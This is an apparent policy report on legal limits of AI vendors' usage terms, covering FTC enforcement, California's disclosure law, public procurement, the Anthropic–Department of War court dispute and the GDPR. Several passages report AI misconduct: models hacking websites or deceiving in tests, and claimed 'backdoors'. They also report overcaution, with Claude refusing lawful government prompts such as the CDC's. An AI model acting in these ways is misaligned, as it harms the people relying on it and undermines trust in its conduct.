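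Suppose a vendor promises to delete chats after 30 days but keeps them for a year. A reasonable user would believe the promise, and it would matter to someone like the teacher, who told a chatbot about a medical condition. The FTC could act on the broken promise even if it was in a privacy policy that the vendor excludes from its contract, as OpenAI does.

One weakness of deception law is that a vendor can avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them. Deception law also does little to enforce a usage policy, because most of those rules are promises by the customer. If a lender ignores Anthropic's rule on human review, Anthropic hasn't deceived anyone. A deception case against Anthropic would be more plausible if it advertised that a person reviews every loan decision made with Claude while knowing that this was often untrue.

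The ban on unfair practices partly fills this gap, since it doesn't depend on a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This half of section 5 is more useful to the loan applicant, who has never read anything from the vendor.

If the FTC proves its case at a hearing, it can order the company to stop, and the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court. Breaking a final order carries a civil penalty for each violation. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum from the statute's original $10,000 to over $50,000, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. Facebook paid no penalty when it settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

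The FTC could also end up enforcing a vendor's terms against the vendor's rivals, because section 5 bans unfair methods of competition. Henderson and Lemley mention that Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI output in violation of OpenAI's policies. Such a case would not require OpenAI to prove a breach of contract.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

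In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC asks about security incidents and safeguards in each subpoena, which is over 50 pages long. The FTC also wants the companies' marketing materials and documents on their privacy policies, which would let it compare what they promised with what they did. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic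 executives on 26 October, and that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands.

These demands gather evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Even if the FTC sues, the case may have little to do with the promises that matter most to ordinary users, such as how long a vendor keeps their chats. But the investigation could affect users everywhere, since Anthropic has told investors that it could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

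The FTC may also have political reasons for choosing its targets. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had just criticised Anthropic over what it called "fraudulent" use of government systems. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and to Curi, the demand for testimony appears to confirm this.

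State attorneys general can also bring such cases. On the day the FTC sent the subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is.

### What the FTC can do for users abroad

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 confirms that the FTC can also protect people outside the United States. It covers deceptive practices in foreign commerce that are likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or that involve "material conduct occurring within the United States". OpenAI and Anthropic make many of their decisions about data in San Francisco, so a broken promise to the teacher could well meet the second test. The Act also allows restitution to "domestic or foreign victims".

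The FTC has used this power to protect foreign customers of an American company. In 2009 it sued a California business that sold electronics to British consumers through websites with British addresses and misled them about where it was based. In a later case against Hardwire (judgment on FindLaw), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that also covered the company's foreign business. That case, however, involved American victims, who had signed up for supposedly free trials of products such as electronic cigarettes.

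The Act also lets the FTC help foreign authorities. The FTC (2023) reported to Congress that it had shared confidential information 175 times, with 43 agencies in 20 countries. It had also issued more than 140 demands for evidence on behalf of 21 agencies from only eight countries.

A country without a privacy regulator can still ask for this help, because the Act covers any foreign agency with the power to enforce laws or investigate. The FTC's help with gathering evidence is mainly for cases of fraud and deception, so Pakistan's Competition Commission, which can punish deceptive marketing under a 2010 statute, should qualify. It could also bring its own case over what a vendor tells Pakistani customers, though it might struggle to collect a fine.

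The teacher can report OpenAI to the FTC for free, but she can't make the agency act, and the FTC Act doesn't let individuals sue. She is also unlikely to get her $5,000 back, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the FTC had mostly used to get refunds for consumers. The FTC was still asking Congress to restore that power in 2023. Foreign victims have the same remedies as Americans, so they lost this route to refunds too.

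She probably has the best chance of help if a leak also affects many Americans. The FTC would then have a strong reason to act, and an order to improve security would benefit her too. Even this limited protection may not last, because the SAFE WEB Act expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

### California's rules for model licences

A legislature can also decide what a vendor's licence must contain. California did this in its AI Transparency Act, which passed in 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act applies to AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must put a "latent disclosure" in this content, which is hidden data that records the provider, the system and its version, and when the system made the content.

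A licensee could alter a model to leave out the hidden data. To prevent this, the original Act said providers had to "require by contract" that licensees keep the disclosure feature, and had to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had disabled it, according to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. The penalty was $5,000 per violation. State authorities could enforce the Act, but individuals couldn't sue under it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

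This version lasted about eight weeks. On 30 September, California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and replaced the revocation rule with a system of notices and reports (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). CalMatters (2026) has the text. The table compares the two versions.

| | Original Act | Since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Which providers | Those with over a million monthly users | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California |
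| When granting a licence | Require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure feature | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| On learning of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licensee's authorisation or send it a notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the model once the provider revokes the licence | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the model or stop using it, and report back |
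| If the licensee doesn't comply | No duty to report it | The provider reports it to the state's Attorney General |

If a provider learns at noon on a Monday that a company has disabled the feature, it has until noon on Thursday to end the company's authorisation or send a notice. If it sends the notice at noon on Thursday, the company has until noon the following Monday to comply. The provider must then report a company that hasn't complied, but the Act sets no deadline for that report. Providers also don't have to look for breaches, so one that never checks may never have to report anything.

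Henderson and Lemley used the original Act as an example of lawmakers relying too heavily on private terms. If they are right that copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, revoking a licence may have little effect on someone who already has a copy. The original Act did order licensees to stop, but only after the provider had revoked the licence.

SB 1000 deals with much of this problem. A licensee's duty to fix the model or stop using it now comes from the statute and begins with a notice, so it no longer depends on whether a court would enforce the licence. This is closer to Henderson and Lemley's recommendation that statutes, rather than companies, distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. But a provider may not be able to identify someone who got the model from a third party, and California might find it hard to enforce its order against a company in Karachi.

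Open-source licences were another difficulty. An earlier draft of SB 1000 would have kept the contract requirement and made providers end a licensee's authorisation within 72 hours. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a commentary on that draft, points out that a developer can't revoke an Apache licence because someone has broken a California statute. A coalition that included GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, also objected. The final version lets the developer comply by sending a notice instead of revoking the licence.

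People in Pakistan may benefit from the Act even though it isn't their law. It requires providers to offer a free public tool that checks whether their system made or altered an image, video or recording. Unless a provider limits access to prevent misuse, a newspaper in Lahore could use the tool to check a suspicious election video. The Act doesn't help the loan applicant, because her score is text.

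Other governments could adapt this approach with a short statute requiring vendors to tell business customers that a person must review loan decisions, and to report any breaches they learn about to the banking regulator. Vendors might then try not to learn about breaches, so the statute would work better if it also directly required lenders to have a person review these decisions.

A government could also approve licences in advance. Henderson and Lemley quote a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that raised the possibility of officials reviewing a model's licence before its developer releases the weights. But approval wouldn't make a licence easier to enforce. Public authorities can often act without relying on the licence. When websites used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent, the San Francisco City Attorney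 sued the websites' owners under California law, while the models' developers took no one to court.

### Conditions on public purchases

A government that buys AI can set conditions in the contract without passing a new statute. For example, a welfare office in Pakistan that wants the Karachi firm's app to help assess benefit claims could require the firm to log how long officials spend on each recommendation and how often they change it, and to let auditors see the logs. The auditors would then find out if an official approved 200 recommendations in ten minutes, which Anthropic would almost certainly miss.

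The office could also require a complaints desk with fixed deadlines and a clause that lets claimants enforce the rules on review and disclosure where local law allows. Because the firm is in Karachi, a claimant could sue it in a Pakistani court and collect any award there.

Storing data locally makes it easier for a local court to order a company to hand over or delete records, but it also makes it easier for the police to get them. In a country without a privacy law, police access could easily matter more.

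Foreign companies have accepted such conditions in India, a lower-middle-income country. Its electronics ministry keeps a list of approved cloud providers for public bodies. To join the list, a provider must keep government data in India and pass an audit by a government testing body. Amazon and Microsoft both qualified before India had a general data protection act. The scheme was designed for cloud services rather than AI models, but a government can buy a model through a cloud provider, as the Karachi firm does.

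Few countries have a market like India's. Suppose a small state buys AI accounts for 5,000 officials at $30 a month each. The contract is worth $1.8 million a year, or 0.009% of the income of a vendor that earns $20 billion. Ten such states buying together would provide less than 0.1%. The vendor might reasonably decide that a special audit for one of them would cost more than the contract was worth.

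Small states sometimes get better deals by buying together. Members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s. But many of those medicines are generics that several manufacturers can supply, while only a few companies offer the most capable AI models.

A small state would therefore do better to ask for conditions that larger customers have already won. Once Anthropic has built a system that lets banks store their own data and hold the encryption keys, offering it to one more customer should cost relatively little. The state can also threaten to run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would let it store data locally without anyone's permission. That threat is credible only if the state has the staff and computers to run the model. It could also set its strictest conditions for local suppliers like the Karachi firm, for which a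 $1.8 million contract would be a major sale.

Purchasing conditions have the same weakness as vendors' own terms, because the supplier usually owes its duties to the buyer rather than to the people affected. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, found a similar problem in American states' rules for their own AI systems. They read 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified can't use it to demand notice.

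Such rules can also disappear quickly. In 2024 a US federal memorandum told agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept human oversight and appeals. Governments often don't set conditions at all. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities, of which only nine had explicit guardrails for AI. These were grants rather than purchases.

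Conditions on public purchases also don't reach the private lender in Lahore, who sells nothing to the government. And a government can use its bargaining power to demand fewer restrictions on its own use of a model, which would leave the people affected with less protection than the vendor's standard terms provide.

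## When the customer is a government

A government can refuse a vendor's standard terms, and a large one can demand changes. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a vendor's terms can restrict a state where statutes don't.

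### What the contract barred

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, which accepted a special usage policy much looser than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

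Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It couldn't see the Department's prompts, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Department had deployed it. By contrast, Anthropic can suspend the Karachi firm's access whenever it suspects a breach.

For a while the Department did not seem to object to the restrictions. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

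The surveillance ban protected only Americans. It would not have stopped the Department from using Claude to monitor the teacher in Lahore.

### What US law already restricted

Anthropic's ban went well beyond the law. No US statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Department's Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and the Department can rewrite it. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they don't forbid a weapon that can do this by itself.

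US law restricts surveillance more tightly. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and a 1978 statute generally requires a court order to wiretap people inside the country for intelligence purposes. But agencies can buy data from commercial brokers, including phone location records that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate didn't.

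AI makes this gap matter more. Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million phones. If an analyst needs an hour per phone to work out where its owner lives, works and worships, the job would take 500 analysts a year. A model could do it far faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument to the Department. According to the California court's order, he thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't planned for.

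### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

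Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as essential, which was at odds with excluding it as a danger.

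Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Civilian agencies also complied, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator.

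Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

In court, Justice Department lawyers read the ban much more narrowly than Hegseth had. They said military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company.

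### Two courts and two statutes

The lawsuits went to different courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review designations under one of the statutes. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

| | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
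| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Advance notice | The government had to give it | The government could give it afterwards |
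| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Department |

In California, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Hegseth's announcement supported the third point, because it attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". So did the memo justifying the designation, in which Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

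The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a threat. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms, which implied that accepting the clause would not have removed the risk.

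Lin also found little evidence of a danger of sabotage. Michael had warned of possible "backdoors" in Claude, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials were meanwhile discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin set aside the designation under section 3252, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. She stressed that the Department could still choose whichever vendor it liked.

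The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, started from a broader definition of risk, according to Bot Mutiny's blog report on the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch" but shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If that training led Claude to refuse a lawful task, in their view, Anthropic would have manipulated the product and denied its function. Its good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

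The majority had examples of Claude's built-in restrictions stopping it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In one incident, which both sides discussed in California, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A refusal like that during a battle could get people killed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

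Anthropic also argued that the Department should have tried a less drastic measure and given it advance notice. Katsas and Rao accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They treated any mistake over notice as harmless, because Anthropic had since put its case to the Department and lost. They agreed that free speech protections covered Anthropic's advocacy but found that it hadn't caused the exclusion.

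Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 Act as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the word appears beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, and she didn't think Congress meant the Act to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

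Henderson's warning is hard to dismiss, because every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, a vendor that accepted "any lawful use" could still become a supply chain risk if its next model refused a lawful military task. The Secretary would have to justify the exclusion, but the majority required little justification here.

The courts disagreed about the meaning of supply chain risk because they were applying different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the statutes don't explain the disagreement about speech, since both courts were applying the same First Amendment to largely the same events. Lin focused on what Hegseth and Michael had said about Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority focused on the refused contract term, which was also plainly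 a cause of the dispute.

### Appeals still pending

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less chance to defend itself than alleged foreign terrorist organisations (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

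The government's appeal against Lin's earlier order, a temporary injunction from March, was also pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. There is no sign of a settlement. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude again, but the Department and its contractors can't use it in the Department's systems.

### The case for each side

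The Department's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Anthropic's board. "Mass surveillance" also has no settled legal meaning, so a vendor that bans it can end up judging individual operations. If the Department used Claude to search a million border-crossing records for one suspect, Anthropic and the Department might well disagree about whether the ban applied. If five vendors each set their own rules, a commander would have to know what each vendor's software was allowed to do.

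Some evidence suggests that this could cause trouble in practice. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. That would be unworkable for missile defence. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but by then officials had reason to wonder whether the company would object to future uses.

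Anthropic's best argument is that its product can be bad at a task even when the task is lawful. A company that makes aircraft parts can refuse to certify one for a new fighter jet without claiming authority over the air force. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it has good reason to know where the model fails. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

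These two positions are mostly compatible. Elected officials can decide what the military does, but they can't make every company take part unless Congress has given them that power. The Department could have ended its contracts with Anthropic and bought a different model. It also had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of weapons systems that its contractors build, since a refusal there would do as much harm as one in its own software. But the argument for democratic control doesn't justify requiring a company that makes army boots to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement did.

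The ban was a promise to Anthropic, and neither side was defending a right that the people under surveillance could enforce. If Anthropic had given up the ban on 27 February, no American would have had a claim against the company for doing so.

### What other vendors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

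OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Since the law requires little and the Department writes the policy, the clause is much weaker than a flat ban. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. After criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

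OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place, and involve staff with security clearances. These limits could be more useful than Anthropic's contractual ban, which Anthropic could not check. But they could also make OpenAI's models more likely to refuse a task, which is what worried the D.C. Circuit's majority. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

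Google's terms are less certain because Google didn't publish them. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google had agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the model isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, so Google couldn't block these uses if they were lawful.

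| Vendor | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| OpenAI | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | Prohibited if intentional |
| Google, as reported | "Not intended" without human oversight | "Not intended" |
| xAI, as reported | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

A proposed purchasing clause could bring similar terms to the rest of the US government. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, published a draft that would let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also stop models from refusing tasks because of the vendor's policies. GSA extended the comment period into April and left the clause out of that spring's update to its main contracts, so it was still a draft at that point.

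If GSA adopts such a clause, Anthropic's victory in California will protect it much less. Lin held that the government may not punish a vendor for criticising it, but she left agencies free to buy only from vendors that accept their terms. A civilian agency could then refuse to buy from Anthropic without labelling it a risk.

### Police and ministries in other countries

A clause that permits "any lawful use" still leaves the US government bound by the Fourth Amendment and the wiretapping statutes. The same clause would restrict a government much less in a country whose laws barely address surveillance or broadly authorise it. In July 2024, Pakistan's government authorised its main intelligence agency, the ISI, to intercept calls and messages under a 1996 telecommunications act. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the ISI could probably use a model to analyse everything it intercepts.

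The surveillance bans in Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms apply to a police force in Lahore just as they do to a shop. To use AI for banned surveillance, the police would need the vendor to approve an exception or would have to use a vendor with weaker rules.

Vendors publish little about these exceptions. Anthropic has had a public page about them since 2024. In the original version, the company said it might let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but would keep its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons and malicious cyber operations. According to the California order, the Department's policy allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a list of the agencies that have exceptions, so a journalist in Lahore can't find out whether the local police have one.

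A vendor's terms can also depend on where the customer is. In 2024 Microsoft banned American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for any facial recognition. It banned police in the rest of the world only from using the service for real-time recognition with mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Police in countries with few surveillance laws thus got the looser rule. Anthropic's contract with the Department similarly protected only Americans from mass surveillance.

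### Enforcing terms against a state

No AI vendor is publicly known to have ended a government's contracted access to a model because the government broke the usage policy. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026, but it doesn't offer its services in China and had never agreed to supply the police there.

The closest case involves cloud services. In August 2025 the Guardian, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet and a Hebrew-language one reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

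Microsoft's decision shows that a vendor can enforce its terms against a state, even one that is an important customer. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the surveillance, and it said it hadn't looked at the customer's content. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article, so the ban made the surveillance less convenient but may not have ended it.

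An AI vendor would find it even harder to detect a breach if a government ran the model on its own secure systems, as the Department did with Claude. The vendor could ask the contractors that built those systems, but Anthropic's experience may discourage others from asking. Michael used the executive's question about the overseas operation as evidence that Anthropic couldn't be trusted.

Most governments have far less power over an American vendor than the US government does. If the police in Lahore demanded an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic could refuse at little cost, because the contract would be a tiny part of its income. Pakistan could block Claude or fine Anthropic, but it couldn't cut the company off from its largest customers. A vendor's terms may therefore restrict a small foreign state more firmly than they restrict the vendor's own government.

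The same small contract also gives the vendor little reason to check what the police are doing. A police force that can't get an exception can run an open-weight model on its own servers. That model might be somewhat weaker, but recognising faces and sorting intercepted messages don't require the best one available.

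## How vendor terms compare with the GDPR

Pakistan has little power over an American AI vendor, but the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, binds companies far outside EU territory. It has applied since May 2018, and it lets a regulator in Rome or Dublin fine a vendor in San Francisco. It also gives rights to some people who have never been to Europe. The teacher in Lahore could have those rights if she chose a chatbot that the GDPR covers, but the loan applicant would still get very little.

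### When the GDPR applies outside Europe

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. An AI vendor is usually the controller for chats in personal accounts and a processor for data that business customers send through its API.

Article 3(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies based on where the company is. It covers any use of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". An establishment can be a subsidiary or a small office, and the people concerned can live anywhere. The law firm Fieldfisher cites an example from guidelines on the article by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. In it, a French company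 that sells to people in North Africa must follow the GDPR for those customers too.

Article 3(2) covers companies with no establishment in the EU, but only when they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor those people's behaviour there. Nationality doesn't matter, so this rule protects a Pakistani student in Munich but not a German engineer in Lahore.

Separate rules apply to data that leaves the EU. A company can send it freely to countries whose laws the European Commission has found adequate. Pakistan isn't one of them, so a company in Berlin that wants to send customer data to Karachi usually has to sign standard contractual clauses with the recipient.

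### The same chat, sent to two vendors

Suppose the teacher types the same message about her medical condition into two chatbots. One belongs to Mistral AI in Paris, and the other to a vendor whose offices, staff and servers are all in the United States.

Article 3(1) covers Mistral's handling of the chat. The EDPB's guidelines, which JD Supra quotes, say that "geographical location is not important" for this rule, which applies wherever the data is processed and wherever the person is. Nothing in Article 3 applies to the American vendor, because it has no establishment in the EU and the teacher isn't there either.

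| What the teacher wants | From Mistral AI | From the US-only vendor |
|---|---|---|
| To see what the vendor holds about her | A right of access, normally within a month | Whatever the vendor's policy offers |
| To have the chat deleted | A right to erasure, with exceptions | Whatever the vendor's terms promise |
| To keep the chat out of training | A right to object or withdraw consent, depending on the vendor's legal basis | An opt-out setting, if there is one |
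| To complain to a regulator | A free complaint to the French authority, CNIL | A report to the FTC, which doesn't have to act |
| Compensation for a leak | Her full loss, including distress, if she proves a breach and the harm | A claim under the vendor's terms, usually subject to a liability cap |

The teacher's chat mentions her health, so Mistral would need a special justification for using that information, such as her explicit consent. She could take CNIL to court if it did not handle her complaint or told her nothing about its progress for three months. She would still have to find and pay a French lawyer if she wanted compensation.

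Someone in Lahore who compared only the vendors' usage policies would probably choose Anthropic over Mistral, and by doing so would give up most of the rights in the table.

OpenAI and Anthropic fall between these two examples, because both have Irish subsidiaries but serve individual users in Pakistan through their American companies. The GDPR would apply to the teacher's ChatGPT account only if OpenAI handled her chats in the context of the Irish company's activities. EU courts interpret that phrase broadly. Fieldfisher explains that an "inextricable link" between the foreign company and its EU establishment is enough, even if the establishment plays no part in handling the data.

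Article 3 applies to particular uses of data, not to a whole company. HSF Kramer (2019), another law firm, gives the example of an Australian company that manages staff records for an international group. The GDPR could cover its records on European staff without covering everything else it does. The teacher could argue that the GDPR covers her chats because OpenAI trains its models on chats from all over the world, and the Irish company then sells those models to Europeans. Under HSF Kramer's approach, that argument looks weak for the storage of her chats and a little stronger for training. No court seems to have decided the question.

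The loan applicant would gain much less than the teacher from a European vendor. If the Karachi firm replaced Claude with a model that Mistral runs in France, Mistral would handle her bank statement as a processor, with some GDPR duties of its own, such as keeping the data secure. But the lender decides on the loan, and using a European processor doesn't bring the lender under the GDPR. It has no office or customers in the EU, so she couldn't use Article 22 to contest an automated refusal.

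### Contracts written by a public body

Standard contractual clauses fall between a statute and a vendor's terms. Two companies sign them as a contract, but the European Commission writes the text, most recently in 2021. The companies choose the version that fits their relationship and fill in details such as the type of data. They may add other terms, but not ones that contradict the clauses or reduce people's rights.

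The clauses solve the privity problem by letting the person the data is about enforce most of them as a third-party beneficiary, without signing anything. The parties can't limit their liability to her, and she can sue in an EU court even if the recipient is outside the EU. She can also ask for a copy of the clauses.

Suppose a bank in Berlin hires the Karachi firm to score its loan applicants. The firm would have to sign the clauses, and a German applicant could sue it in Germany if it misused her bank statement. Collecting damages from a company in Karachi might be difficult, but the version of the clauses for this kind of relationship also makes the bank liable to her for harm the firm causes. The applicant in Lahore would have no such claim against anyone, even if her bank statement were on the same server and scored by the same software.

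The clauses also require the bank and the firm to consider, before signing, whether Pakistani law would stop the firm from keeping its promises. That would include considering the ISI's power to intercept communications. If the authorities demand the data, the firm must tell the bank when the law allows it, and must challenge the demand if it has good grounds to think it unlawful.

The table compares the clauses with vendors' terms and the GDPR itself.

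| | Vendor's terms | Standard contractual clauses | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The vendor | The European Commission | The European Parliament and the member states' governments |
| Who is bound | The vendor and its customer | The company that sends the data and the one that receives it | Companies and most public bodies within Article 3 |
| Who holds rights | Usually only the parties | The parties and the person the data is about | The person the data is about |
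| Who investigates | The vendor | The parties and an EU regulator | National regulators |
| Maximum sanction | Loss of the account, plus damages that are often capped | Uncapped compensation, and an end to the data transfers | A fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus orders to stop |
| How the rules change | The vendor publishes a new version | The Commission adopts a new decision | The EU passes new legislation |

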